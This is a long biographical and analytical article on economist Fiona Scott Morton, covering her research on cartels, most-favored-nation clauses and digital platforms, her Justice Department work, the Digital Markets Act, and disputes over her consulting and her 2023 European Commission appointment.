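# Fiona Scott Morton: career and work on competition, digital markets and AI

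## Training, research on market power and the Justice Department

Fiona Scott Morton is an American economist at the Yale School of Management who studies how firms gain and keep market power. A firm has market power when it can profitably keep its prices above the competitive level or its quality below it. Her field is industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and what determines market structure. Much of her work informs antitrust, the law against cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of monopoly, which is called competition law outside the United States.

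Her career is relevant to AI because a few firms sell the most capable systems, and governments must decide how far ordinary competition law should govern them. Her author page at ProMarket, a competition-policy outlet of the University of Chicago, lists an article on how US states could help slow AI down without the federal government. The article responds to the AI industry's call for an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate their own regulation.

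Scott Morton has studied the most-favored-nation clause (MFN) since her first papers. An MFN is a promise or rule that one buyer or sales channel gets terms at least as good as any other. Her early work showed how a clause that looks good for its holder can raise prices for everyone else, and she later studied the versions that online platforms impose on sellers.

### Education and posts

Scott Morton earned a BA in economics from Yale in 1989 and a PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1994. Her doctoral advisers were Nancy Rose and Jerry Hausman, according to the curriculum vitae she gave to a congressional hearing (Scott Morton, 2019). She taught at Stanford's business school from 1994 and at Chicago's from 1997, then moved to Yale in 1999. According to the curriculum vitae, she became a full professor in 2002 and was senior associate dean from 2006 to 2010, though ProMarket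 and others give 2007 as the start of the deanship.

As of late 2026 she holds Yale's Theodore Nierenberg chair in economics and teaches antitrust at Yale Law School as an adjunct professor. She founded and directs the Thurman Arnold Project, a competition-policy program at Yale, and is a senior fellow at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. She is also an academic affiliate of the consulting firm Charles River Associates, according to CRA's *Fiona Scott Morton* page.

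### Price wars against newcomers

Much of antitrust depends on what happens when a newcomer enters a profitable market. The Chicago School, which has dominated US courts since about 1980, expects entry and efficiency to correct most market power. Its writers doubted that established firms would start a price war to drive an entrant out, a practice called predatory pricing. They argued that a firm would have to recover its losses later by charging high prices, which would attract another entrant. A cartel would also have to divide the losses among its members.

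*Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton 1996) studies the British shipping cartels of 1879–1929, which no antitrust law restrained. The cartels, called conferences, ran the scheduled cargo services between Britain and South Africa, India and the Far East. Members agreed on freight rates and sailing schedules. They also bound customers with a deferred rebate, typically 10% of six months' freight charges. A merchant received it only after using conference ships exclusively for those six months and the next six to nine. A merchant who tried an entrant's ships could therefore lose 10% of a year's freight charges.

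She assembled 47 cases of entry from company histories, correspondence and Lloyd's Register, an annual list of the world's ships and their owners. In 14 of them, the conference responded with a price war, which she counted only if prices fell by more than 20%. A typical war halved rates for about three months.

In her model, the conference does not know exactly how much money an entrant has behind it. Fighting is profitable when the probability that the entrant will give up, multiplied by the profits the conference would otherwise have to share, exceeds the expected cost of the war. A rich entrant is expensive to fight and unlikely to leave, so the conference should mainly fight weak ones. Economists call this the "long purse" theory of predation.

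The data fit this theory reasonably well. The probability of a price war was about 36% higher for a shipping line less than five years old than for an older one. Lines with large fleets faced fewer wars, as did lines that entered while trade on the route was growing. The time since a conference's last war made no measurable difference, so the data don't support the rival theory that cartels fought to refresh a reputation for toughness. Six of the wars ended when the entrant left, and eight ended when the cartel admitted it.

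Fourteen wars are a small sample, and several of the estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level. She also used age as a proxy for cash reserves, which she could not observe. Without cost records, she could not apply the usual legal tests, which compare the suspect price with the seller's cost. Two pieces of evidence count strongly against the view that the "wars" were ordinary competition in bad years. When a conference admitted an entrant, rates returned to exactly their pre-war level, although the entrant's ships were still there. Members also wrote in their letters of "punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates", referring to a shipowner who had entered their trade.

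Social status probably mattered as well as money. *Fiona M. Scott Morton* (Deng, 2011), a review of her research for antitrust lawyers, describes her follow-up study of the same cartels with the sociologist Joel Podolny. Entrants whose owners had high social status were 40% less likely to face predation than those whose owners had low status.

### Why a guaranteed lowest price can raise prices

Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. From 1991, Congress required participating drug makers to give Medicaid the lowest price they offered any buyer, which was in effect a most-favored-nation (MFN) clause for one very large customer.

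A made-up example shows how the rule changes the maker's incentives. A drug costs $10 a pack to produce and sells for $100. Medicaid buys 30 packs. A hospital group will buy 10 packs at $60 but will otherwise go elsewhere. Without the rule, the maker earns $500 by accepting the hospital group's offer. With the rule, it must also cut Medicaid's price to $60, which loses it $1,200, so it refuses the offer. If Medicaid bought only five packs, the maker would lose just $200 on them and the discount would still be profitable. The rule should therefore harm other buyers most where Medicaid is a large part of the market.

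Competitors respond too. A generic manufacturer has less need to keep its price low when it knows the branded firm can no longer afford to discount. Both sellers can end up charging more without agreeing to do so.

In *The Strategic Response by Pharmaceutical Firms to the Medicaid Most-Favored-Customer Rules* (1997), Scott Morton compared drug prices from 1989 to 1991, before and after the rules changed. Prices of branded drugs that faced generic competition rose by 4% on average. Generic firms raised their prices more where they had fewer competitors. Prices of patented brands did not rise significantly, perhaps because sellers without competition had offered few discounts. The effects were larger for drugs with a high share of Medicaid sales, as expected.

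The rule shifted costs to other buyers, but Medicaid did pay less, so whether the rule was a mistake overall is a separate question. A Stanford Graduate School of Business release put the savings to federal and state governments at $1.8 billion in 1994, partly offset by higher spending at other federal agencies such as the Veterans Administration.

Three years of data are also too few to show how long the effect lasted. Duggan and Scott Morton (2005), in *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement*, examined the effect again using the 200 top-selling drugs of 1997 and 2002. According to Deng, a Medicaid share 10 percentage points higher was associated with an average price 7 to 10% higher. Drugs that many Medicaid patients take may differ from others in ways that also affect price, so a change in the law provides a better test. The Affordable Care Act made such a change in 2010 by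 raising the minimum rebate that makers owe Medicaid on every sale. A maker that already owes a large rebate can give a private buyer a discount of the same size without owing Medicaid more. *Profiting from Most-Favored-Customer Procurement Rules* estimates that the change cut drug spending outside Medicaid by 2.5%, and the paper's bargaining model suggests that the MFN is the likely reason.

Under Medicare Part D, the drug benefit for older Americans, private plans can win discounts by threatening to leave a drug off their list of covered medicines or steer patients to a competitor's product. Manufacturers remain free to offer other customers even lower prices. Mark Duggan and Scott Morton found that the program lowered branded drug prices by about 20% on average, Deng reports.

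### Car buyers and the internet

With Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso, Scott Morton also examined how shopping online changed the balance between car dealers and their customers. Buyers who used an internet referral service, which puts a shopper in touch with a dealer, paid 1.5 to 2.2% less than they would have paid offline, according to Deng. However, people who went online in those years may simply have been better at bargaining. One of the studies, from 2006, matched buyers' survey answers to their purchase records, which lets researchers compare similar customers but cannot remove every difference between them.

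Offline, African-American and Hispanic buyers paid on average 2.1% more than white buyers for identical cars. Income, education, search costs and other observable factors accounted for about two thirds of that gap. The gap almost disappeared online. One plausible reason is that a dealer who receives a request through a website has less information for guessing how much the customer will pay. The estimates date from the early years of online car sales, and a discount that dealers gave to a minority of informed shoppers might not last once everyone shops online.

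### Chief economist at the Antitrust Division

In May 2011 Scott Morton took leave from Yale to become Deputy Assistant Attorney General for Economic Analysis at the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, a post usually called chief economist. *Antitrust Division Senior Leadership Named*, a 2009 Department of Justice press release, lists four deputies, with one overseeing economic analysis, two overseeing civil matters and one handling international, policy and appellate work. Scott Morton led almost fifty economists until December 2012. The Division's economists work out which products compete with each other, what a merger would do to prices and whether a company's conduct harms its customers. Their analysis has to withstand scrutiny from a judge, because the Division must sue to block a merger.

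The Division filed one such suit on May 23, 2011, against H&R Block's purchase of TaxACT. The two companies ranked second and third in digital do-it-yourself tax software, behind Intuit. The case depended on how the court defined the market, because the merger would do little harm to competition if customers would readily switch to an accountant or to pen and paper. Judge Beryl Howell accepted the narrower market of digital products, in which Intuit and the merged firm would have held about 90% of sales, and blocked the deal on October 31, 2011.

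AT&T's $39 billion bid for T-Mobile USA would have reduced the number of national mobile carriers from four to three. The Division sued on August 31, 2011, arguing that T-Mobile's low prices put pressure on its larger competitors. AT&T replied that the merger would ease a shortage of radio spectrum and improve service. AT&T abandoned the bid on December 19, 2011, before any court ruled on the merger's likely effects.

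The e-books case also involved an MFN. Amazon was selling many new e-books at $9.99, which publishers thought was too low. Apple offered them contracts under which the publisher would set the retail price and Apple would keep 30%. The MFN required the publisher to match in Apple's store any lower price elsewhere. As long as Amazon charged $9.99, a publisher would have to charge $9.99 at Apple too and would keep about $7, so each publisher had a strong reason to take control of Amazon's prices. The Division sued Apple and five publishers on April 11, 2012. Judge Denise Cote ruled on July 10, 2013 that Apple had conspired with the publishers to raise prices, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in June 2015. One of the three appeals judges dissented because he saw Apple's entry as a welcome challenge to Amazon's dominance.

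Credit for these outcomes belongs to the Division. It filed the H&R Block complaint in the month Scott Morton arrived, and the Apple trial came after she had left. A May 2019 profile of her in The New Republic faulted the Obama-era Division for approving a series of airline mergers and Ticketmaster's merger with Live Nation. But the Division cleared the Ticketmaster deal and the merger of United and Continental in 2010, before she joined, and let American Airlines merge with US Airways under a settlement in November 2013, after she had left.

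### The dispute with the Chicago School

Scott Morton has since become one of the Chicago School's sharper critics. She argues that it captured antitrust in the 1980s with economics that was already dated, and that it gave judges and officials who were reluctant to enforce the law a respectable reason not to. At a conference in March 2019, she attacked her opponents' frequent use of the words "chilling" and "humble" about enforcement, and told the audience that "humble" means "I don't want to enforce the antitrust laws." When the law professor Daniel Crane cited Michigan's 122 craft breweries as evidence of healthy competition, she answered that most people do not drink craft beer. The New Republic reported that two companies held around 65% of the national beer market. She told the magazine that she had long held these views but had kept quieter while few others shared them.

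Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago, set out a serious answer from the Chicago side in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He argued that courts err in both directions, but that wrongly condemning a useful practice is harder to correct than wrongly allowing a harmful one. A monopoly's high prices draw in competitors who eventually wear it down, whereas a bad precedent binds every other firm and no competitor can undo it. Price cuts are the clearest example, since a company that fears a predatory pricing suit may keep its prices up, and its customers then pay more. The Supreme Court took a similar view in its 1986 *Matsushita* decision, describing predatory pricing schemes as "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

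Scott Morton's shipping data are evidence against the strong version of this claim. The conferences fought 14 of 47 entrants and drove out six. But they operated legally, could compensate one another for losses and could use the deferred rebate to keep their customers, so the study provides little evidence of how common predation is under modern law.

Some of her other findings are consistent with the Chicago view. In the generic drug industry between 1984 and 1994, she found that larger brand revenues attracted more entrants and that brand advertising did not deter them. With Judith Chevalier, she studied states where only licensed funeral homes could sell caskets. When courts lifted the restriction, casket prices fell and the price of funeral services rose by nearly as much. This fits the Chicago theory of a single monopoly profit, under which a firm with power over one product gains nothing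 by tying a second, competitive product to it. Deng called her "pragmatic, non-doctrinaire" in 2011, which is fair on this record. How much harm a court's reluctance to intervene does depends on how quickly competitors enter, and she found different results for drugs and for shipping.

Some of the doubts come from outside Chicago. Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, in one paper, and Nathan Miller, in another, question whether market power has risen across the economy and, if it has, whether lax enforcement is the cause. ProMarket lists an article in which Scott Morton and the law professor Jonathan Baker challenge both papers. Shapiro preceded Scott Morton as the Division's chief economist and has written several papers with her.

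She says her antitrust policy work showed her a gap between economists and lawyers. Economists could identify a new way of harming consumers, but lawyers would reply that it fitted no precedent and that they did not know how to challenge it. Hardly anyone in government or universities saw closing that gap as their job. She began with MFNs, the clauses she knew best. In 2013, within months of leaving the Division, she and the law professor Steven Salop published a proposal for how enforcers should deal with them.

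## How digital platforms exclude rivals, and her remedies

The 2013 proposal dealt with MFNs between sellers and buyers. From 2018 Scott Morton turned increasingly to digital platforms, businesses that connect groups of users, such as shoppers and sellers, and set the terms on which they deal. She also continued to write about antitrust in general. Her 2019 research review for the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, *Modern U.S. antitrust theory and evidence amid rising concerns of market power*, describes how US courts since the 1970s have condemned fewer kinds of conduct and demanded more proof of harm. She came to think that stricter courts would not be enough in digital markets, and by 2019 she was also calling for a regulator.

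### Platform MFNs

A platform MFN forbids sellers from charging less elsewhere than they charge on the platform. It differs from the Medicaid rule she studied in the 1990s because the platform earns a commission on each sale instead of buying the product itself, and because the clause controls the prices shoppers see on competing sites.

For example, a seller who needs to keep $80 from each sale must charge $100 on a platform that takes 20%. On a rival platform that takes 10%, the seller could charge $88.89, which would give shoppers a reason to switch. If the first platform forbids lower prices elsewhere, the seller must charge $100 on the rival too, so the rival cannot use its lower fee to win customers. The first platform can then raise its fee with less risk. If it takes 30%, the seller must charge $114.29 on both platforms, and shoppers cannot avoid the increase by switching.

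Baker and Scott Morton applied this reasoning to hotel booking sites in *Antitrust Enforcement Against Platform MFNs* (2018). In their example, a hotel receives $70 from a $100 room after a 30% commission. A new site charging 15% could list the room at $90 and leave the hotel with $76.50. The traveler and the hotel would both gain, but the older site's MFN clause forbids the lower price. The clause also helps sites that coordinate their commissions, because a site that cuts its commission still cannot offer cheaper rooms.

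Hotels may accept the clause because they would lose too much business by leaving a large booking site, or because weaker price competition raises their profits too. A "wide" MFN covers all other outlets, while a "narrow" one covers only the hotel's own website, so other booking sites can still offer lower prices.

The usual defense of these clauses is that they prevent free-riding. Booking sites spend money on advertising and tools for comparing hotels, and they recover it only when a guest books through them. A guest who finds a hotel on Booking.com and then books more cheaply on the hotel's website has used the service without paying for it. If enough guests do this, the site will invest less and travelers will lose something they value.

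Baker and Scott Morton accept the logic but doubt that the problem is usually serious. Many travelers will not bother to search on one site and book on another, especially if the first already holds their payment details. Hotels could also pay directly for the exposure they receive. A study they cite found that after Germany banned narrow MFNs, prices fell, hotels listed more rooms on booking sites and the sites left their commissions unchanged. Another found that prices fell in France, Italy and Spain.

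Both studies cover one industry soon after the change, so they cannot rule out a slow decline in investment. Baker and Scott Morton also cite models by the economists Chengsi Wang and Julian Wright in which platforms invest too little without any MFN. In these models, wide MFNs still leave consumers worse off, but narrow ones sometimes help them.

European authorities acted first. Amazon dropped its price rule in Europe in 2013, during British and German investigations, but kept it in the United States for several more years. These cases are harder under US law, because a plaintiff must prove an agreement that restrains trade or show that the platform has monopoly power, which courts hesitate to infer from a market share below 70%. In June 2018 the Supreme Court added another obstacle in *Ohio v. American Express*, a case about the card company's rules for merchants. The Court required plaintiffs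 to show harm to merchants and cardholders taken together.

The Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging among other things that the company punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere. That November, Scott Morton told ProMarket that Amazon's use of platform most-favored-nation clauses was "aggressive" and kept out rivals that would have competed on price. As of September 2026, the case had not gone to trial.

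### Platform annexation

Drivers often keep both Uber and Lyft open and take the better offer. Economists call this use of several platforms multi-homing. It helps small platforms survive and limits the share of each payment that a large platform can keep (its take rate).

In *Platform Annexation* (2021), Scott Morton and the Stanford economist Susan Athey use "platform annexation" to describe a large platform taking control of an adjacent tool or service and operating it in a way that impedes efficient multi-homing. Their main example is Google's purchase of DoubleClick.

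Online publishers sell advertising space through exchanges, where advertisers bid for it. In the mid-2000s DoubleClick sold the leading publisher ad server, a program that manages the space and compares offers from different exchanges. It had at least 60% of the market, and its customers included the New York Times. While DoubleClick was independent, it had good reason to connect publishers to any exchange that would pay them more.

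Google agreed to buy the company in 2007. The purchase let it earn a share of every sale that the ad server sent to Google's own exchange. Athey and Scott Morton describe how Google altered the server to favor that exchange, for instance by letting the exchange see competing bids before placing its own. Google also directed the many small advertisers from its search business to its exchange and withheld them from rival exchanges. As rivals lost sales, they had fewer advertisers and less data, so publishers gained less from using them. Google could then keep more of what advertisers paid.

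Several things kept publishers from switching to another ad server. The loss on each sale was small at first and hard to detect, because Google disclosed little about its fees. Changing servers was expensive, and Google could refuse to connect its exchange to the new server. A publisher that stayed also weakened rival exchanges, but most of that harm fell on others.

Ordinary vertical integration, in which a company merges with its supplier, can lower prices. Athey and Scott Morton use the example of a chicken supplier with market power that sells to the retailer Costco. The supplier adds a markup and Costco adds another. A merged company would remove the first markup and could profitably sell more chickens at a lower price. That merger resolves a conflict of interest between the two businesses, whereas the DoubleClick purchase created one, because a tool that had served publishers' interests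 now belonged to a company that profited from paying them less.

Their argument is also a response to the Chicago theory of a single monopoly profit, which fitted Scott Morton's own findings on funeral homes. In that theory, a firm's power over its main product is fixed. In the advertising case, control of the second product increases the firm's power over its main product by depriving rival exchanges of business.

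The authors do not condemn every such purchase, because a small platform usually wants more multi-homing and users may abandon a biased tool if good alternatives exist. For large platforms, they recommend close merger review and, after a purchase, monitoring or regulation to keep tools and platforms compatible with their rivals. The paper offers a theory and a case study but no estimate of how much publishers lost. Both authors disclosed consulting for large technology companies, in Scott Morton's case Amazon and Apple.

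### The Stigler report and its digital regulator

In 2019 Scott Morton chaired a group on market structure and antitrust at the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The group was part of a committee of more than 30 academics, policymakers and other experts, which released its final report that September, according to the Stigler Center's *Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms* (2019).

Her group attributed the concentration of digital markets to several of their features. Network effects make a service more useful as more people join, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Software is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional user, so the largest company often has the lowest cost per user. Data collected through one service can improve another. Users also tend to keep defaults, such as the search engine already installed on their phone. These features are lawful and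 some benefit users, but together they can keep out even a better product.

Market power can do harm even when a service is free. Scott Morton told a House subcommittee in July 2019 that competition might have pushed the price below zero, so that companies would pay their users (*Testimony of Fiona M. Scott Morton, Ph.D*, 2019). Companies without strong competitors can also show more advertising, protect privacy less or promote addictive content.

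The report proposed a specialist regulator, the Digital Authority. Its strictest rules would apply to companies with "bottleneck power", meaning that users rely mainly on one provider and other businesses cannot reach those users elsewhere at a reasonable cost. The authority could require such a company to connect with competing services or let users take their data with them. It could also review acquisitions too small to attract attention under ordinary merger law.

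Scott Morton presented regulation and antitrust as complements. Antitrust cases could stop a platform from excluding or buying a competitor, while the regulator made entry easier. She also answered the argument that start-ups need the prospect of a sale to a large platform to attract funding. She argued that this prospect encourages founders to imitate the platform's existing business, which may involve little innovation. If the law protected start-ups from exclusion, investors could profit from their growth as competitors. She conceded that officials often cannot tell early on whether a start-up will complement a platform or compete with it.

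A regulator might come to serve the companies it oversees, an argument made famous in 1971 by George Stigler, the Chicago economist after whom the center is named. A digital regulator would be especially vulnerable because it would deal with a few very rich companies that know far more about their products than it does. Continued antitrust enforcement would provide some protection, but the Supreme Court held in its 2004 *Trinko* decision that antitrust adds less where a regulator already supervises competition. A weak regulator could therefore make the courts less willing to act.

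Critics also expect regulation to slow innovation. *Why Misinformed Assumptions About Digital Markets Matter*, an industry-backed review from the Disruptive Competition Project, criticized the Stigler report within months of its publication. In October 2020, the House subcommittee's staff proposed reforms in a report that cited Scott Morton's work. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, argued that these reforms could make markets less dynamic and leave consumers worse off.

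Scott Morton acknowledged a trade-off between faster innovation and broad benefits to society. If platforms could build autonomous vehicles and extend human life, she wrote, they could also follow the law and help to write better laws. This argument rebuts the claim that companies could not cope with regulation, but it does not deal with regulatory capture or show how much innovation would be lost.

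### The Thurman Arnold Project

Scott Morton launched the Thurman Arnold Project at Yale in August 2019. Arnold, a Yale law professor, greatly expanded antitrust enforcement as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division from 1938 to 1943. Scott Morton said at the launch that enforcement and competition policy were "lagging behind academic knowledge". The project was meant to narrow the gap between economists and lawyers that she had noticed in her policy work. The Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network provided the first funding. Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2019) described plans for research and conferences focused particularly on digital platforms.

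The project has also produced an antitrust syllabus, which instructors can divide into modules, and videos in which Yale faculty explain the economics of enforcement, according to the legal research blog beSpacific. Two fellows left the project in 2020 over Scott Morton's consulting, but it continues. The conference program of Fordham Law School's *Competition Law Institute* lists David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, as a project fellow.

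### The roadmap papers and the courts

In 2020 Scott Morton and David Dinielli, a lawyer advising the Omidyar Network, published three "roadmap" papers. They used public evidence, much of it from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, to argue that existing US law could support cases over Facebook's social network, Google search and Google's advertising technology. Federal agencies brought all three cases, with mixed results by late 2026.

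The Facebook paper argued that the company, now called Meta, protected its position by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by restricting other apps' access to its network. It said users had weaker privacy as a result. The FTC filed a similar case in December 2020 and asked the court to undo both purchases. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. He found that the FTC had not proved a current monopoly, because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube for users' time. Market definition also decided the H&R Block case, which the government won.

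The ruling leaves open whether the purchases harmed competition when Meta made them, in 2012 and 2014. The rise of TikTok is good evidence for the Chicago view that new entrants can erode a dominant firm's position. But TikTok rose several years after the purchases, and users may have had worse services in the meantime.

The search paper, which fared better, focused on the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, and on Google's treatment of specialized services such as travel search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled on August 5, 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through its default contracts, for which it paid $26.3 billion in 2021. He had rejected the claim about specialized services in 2023 for lack of evidence that the conduct harmed competition. In September 2025 he restricted exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with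 competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

The advertising case came closest to her theory. The law firm Jenner & Block explained in *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* that the search case concerned distribution agreements, while this one concerned how Google had connected its own products. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on April 17, 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and unlawfully tied the two together. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists the practices involved. "First Look" gave Google's exchange the first chance to buy advertising space, and "Last Look" let it see the best competing bid before making its own.

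Brinkema accepted only part of the government's case. She dismissed the claim that Google monopolized a separate market for advertisers' networks, as Digiday reported, and found that the government had not shown that the DoubleClick purchase itself was anticompetitive. Her ruling therefore supports Athey and Scott Morton's account of what Google did with the ad server more than their argument for scrutinizing such mergers.

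On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale of Google's exchange and instead restricted the company's conduct, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). The Justice Department praised the order to open up Google's advertising technology but did not rule out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The remedy resembles the compatibility rules that Athey and Scott Morton recommended, but a court must now supervise a company that still owns both the tool and the exchange. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that federal agencies had by then failed in all three attempts to break up a major technology company.

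### The case for the Digital Markets Act

Google completed its purchase of DoubleClick in March 2008, more than 18 years before Brinkema's decision on remedies. By then a court could restrain Google, but it could not undo the loss of competitors that had left the market or never entered it. Such delays are central to Scott Morton's case for setting rules in advance.

The European Union took that approach in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main obligations have applied since March 2024. The law bars the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, from ranking their own products above competitors' in search results and from using platform MFNs, wide or narrow. They must also let outside developers use certain features of their operating systems. Unlike a US agency, the European Commission does not have to define a market and prove harm in each case. It can fine a company up to 10% of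 its worldwide revenue.

Writing for Bruegel in 2024, Scott Morton praised the DMA's treatment of app stores. The law requires Apple and Google to give competing stores the technical information and functions that their own stores use. A right to enter would help little if Apple or Google could make a competing store slow or awkward to use. She and several other economists have called the principle "equitable interoperability", meaning that a competitor can connect to a platform on the same terms as the platform's own services. She has urged the United States to adopt the DMA's principles, arguing that the law should restore competition "with minimal harmful side effects".

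Apple disagrees about the law's side effects. It has delayed several features in Europe, including one that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac, saying that opening them to competitors, as the law requires, would endanger users' privacy and security. In September 2025 it called for the law's repeal. Google removed some direct links to Google Maps from its European search results, which made a common task less convenient. These changes harm users, but the harm is hard to measure. Apple decides which features to withhold, and it has a financial interest in blaming the law.

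Rules set in advance have not ended litigation either. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, about a year after the obligations took effect, and Apple challenged its fine in court. Enforcement was still much faster than in the American cases. But the DMA leaves less room for individual circumstances, since it gives companies no general defense that a banned practice benefits consumers. A gatekeeper cannot keep a narrow MFN by proving that it prevents free-riding, though this does little harm if Baker and Scott Morton are right that such cases are rare.

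The DMA is weaker on acquisitions. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital businesses. The Commission can bar a gatekeeper from acquisitions for a limited period for systematically breaking the rules, but it has no general power under the DMA to block them. The Stigler report recommended giving its proposed regulator that power.

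## Consulting for technology companies and the European Commission post

Scott Morton argued for tighter rules on large platforms while working as a paid consultant, including for companies those rules would apply to. Critics objected to this in the United States in 2020. They objected again in 2023, when the European Commission chose her as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew before starting.

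### What economic consultants do

Antitrust cases often depend on questions that a judge or jury cannot answer alone, such as which products compete or what prices would have been without the disputed conduct, so each side hires economists. A consulting firm's staff usually collect the data and build the models, directed by a senior academic. An expert witness files written reports and answers the other side's questions under oath. Other consultants advise a company privately during a merger review or an investigation, and the public may never learn their names.

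Scott Morton testified for the drug maker Regeneron in its suit against Amgen, according to the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Amgen offered rebates to pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. The rebates linked Amgen's cholesterol drug to two of its unrelated anti-inflammatory drugs. A benefit manager that switched to Regeneron's cholesterol drug could also lose rebates on the other two Amgen drugs, and Regeneron would have had to make up the difference. A second economist, Divya Mathur, estimated damages of $135.6 million, and the jury awarded that amount plus $271.2 million in punitive damages, according to Analysis Group's *Regeneron Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Amgen Inc*.

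Governments and companies recruit from the same small group of specialists. *Quand l'UE (ne) recrute (pas)* (Alayrac, 2024), which draws on an interview with Scott Morton, attributes this to the history of industrial organization, a field that universities long neglected and that companies supplied with scarce data and paid work. The Commission created the chief economist's post in 2003, after judges annulled several of its decisions for weak economic analysis. Alayrac tracked the careers of 63 of the 68 people who served on the chief economist's team between 2003 and 2022. More than 60% had worked for consulting firms or other private companies. About half later left the Commission, and over three quarters of those went into the private sector.

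This overlap gives officials useful experience but also creates conflicts of interest. A conflict exists when someone who owes the public an impartial judgment has a financial reason to favor one side, whether or not she acts on it. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account but does not remove it. Bias means the interest has changed her judgment, which is much harder to prove because nobody can observe what she would have concluded without the client.

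### Her known clients

According to the curriculum vitae she gave Congress, Scott Morton was a senior consultant at CRA from 2006 until she joined the Justice Department in 2011, and she returned to CRA in 2013. In July 2020 she said she had begun advising Amazon within the past year and Apple several years earlier, according to Competition Policy International's *Yale Economist Advises Amazon And Apple On Antitrust Issues*. ProMarket noted in November 2023 that her work for Amazon had ended more than two years earlier.

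She also advised Microsoft on its $69 billion purchase of the video-game company Activision Blizzard. In July 2023, a Politico article quoted in Imperial College London's *Top US economist under fire taking EU job* described this as her most recent work for a large technology company. That year, campaign groups listed Sanofi and Pfizer among her former clients.

Scott Morton's consulting continued after the European dispute. On July 27, 2023, eight days after she gave up the post, the Commission opened an investigation into Microsoft, which it suspected of shutting out competitors by tying its Teams software to its Office programs. It settled the case on September 12, 2025. Scott Morton worked with the team that supported Microsoft, according to CRA's *European Commission concludes Microsoft Teams investigation*, which does not give the date she started. In the Regeneron case, she testified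 for a company that said a competitor's bundling had shut it out. Her work for the two companies is not necessarily inconsistent, because the facts of the cases differ.

### The 2020 disclosure dispute

On July 17, 2020, Bloomberg News' *Star critic of Big Tech has side gig working for Amazon, Apple* reported that Scott Morton was advising the two companies while they faced federal antitrust investigations. She had not mentioned the work in her recent roadmap papers on Google and Facebook. She replied that Apple and Amazon had not paid for the papers, which were about other companies, and that she usually disclosed her clients when speaking at conferences. She added, "I work for companies that I'm comfortable are not breaking the law."

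Three days later the journalist David Dayen, who had profiled her for The New Republic in 2019, criticized her in The American Prospect. He acknowledged that she had disclosed her consulting work on a panel in June. But Congress was investigating all four companies, and she was publishing cases against Google and Facebook while Amazon and Apple paid her. Dayen argued that this steered policymakers away from her clients. He saw little difference between Google favoring YouTube in its search results and Amazon favoring its own brands, or between Facebook's acquisitions and Apple's.

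Dayen also pointed to her July 2019 Washington Post opinion article, "Why 'Breaking Up' Big Tech Probably Won't Work", in which she preferred other remedies to breakups and did not disclose her work for Apple. She told him that the article was only about Facebook and that she had not yet started working for Amazon. The first part of this defense is weak because the article mentioned Apple twice, its headline referred to the whole industry, and she opposed a remedy that some politicians wanted to apply to Apple. The Post itself added a note that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owned the newspaper.

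Her defense of the roadmap papers is better, though incomplete. The search paper criticized Google's default contracts, and Apple receives the largest share of the payments, so Apple stood to lose money if the government won the case she proposed. This counts against the theory that she was serving her client, but Apple's stake was also a good reason to tell readers about the client. Amazon stood to benefit, since it competes with Google for advertising.

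Scott Morton was also advising the House Judiciary Committee's inquiry into all four companies. She testified in July 2019, and in April 2020 she and 11 other economists wrote to the committee urging it to strengthen antitrust law. The CV she submitted for the hearing listed her post at CRA, so the committee had notice that she did consulting, but the entry did not name any clients.

Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor and critic of monopolies, called on Scott Morton to step down as director of the Thurman Arnold Project. She remained director, but two fellows, Stacy Mitchell and Sanjukta Paul, resigned. Vice covered the resignations in *Yale Antitrust Scholars Resign Because Director Advises Apple, Amazon*. Mitchell said that Scott Morton's paid work made it difficult for the project to achieve its purpose and was at odds with Arnold's legacy. She objected to the conflict itself, which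 disclosure would not have resolved, although the 2021 platform annexation paper did carry a disclosure.

### Appointment and withdrawal in 2023

The Commission advertised the chief economist's job on March 7, 2023. EU staff rules require employees to be citizens of a member state unless the institution allows an exception. The Commission allowed one in advance, which it had never done for this post, according to Renouveau et Démocratie's *The procedure for appointing DG COMP's Chief Economist* (2023), a critical account by an EU staff union. Applications closed on April 14, and a week later Bloomberg Law reported that Scott Morton would get the job.

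Critics suspected that officials had chosen her before the competition began. The timing is consistent with that, but also with officials wanting more candidates from a small specialty. Eleven people applied and four met the eligibility criteria, three of them EU citizens. Candidates had interviews and a day of tests, and two finalists then met Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition. Scott Morton told Alayrac that none of her recruiters had mentioned her consulting.

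Six organizations had already raised the issue in a letter on May 2, which asked the Commission not to appoint her. They cited her work for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft and the undisclosed conflict in the Washington Post article. The letter attracted little attention at the time. One of the six, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, warned in *DIGITAL SME warns the European Commission on the potential appointment* that she would have to stay out of any case involving those companies.

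The European Commission appointed her on July 11, to start on September 1, according to its *Appointment of new Chief Competition Economist* (2023). She would have been the first woman and the first person from outside the EU to hold the post. On July 13, two French ministers asked the Commission to reconsider.

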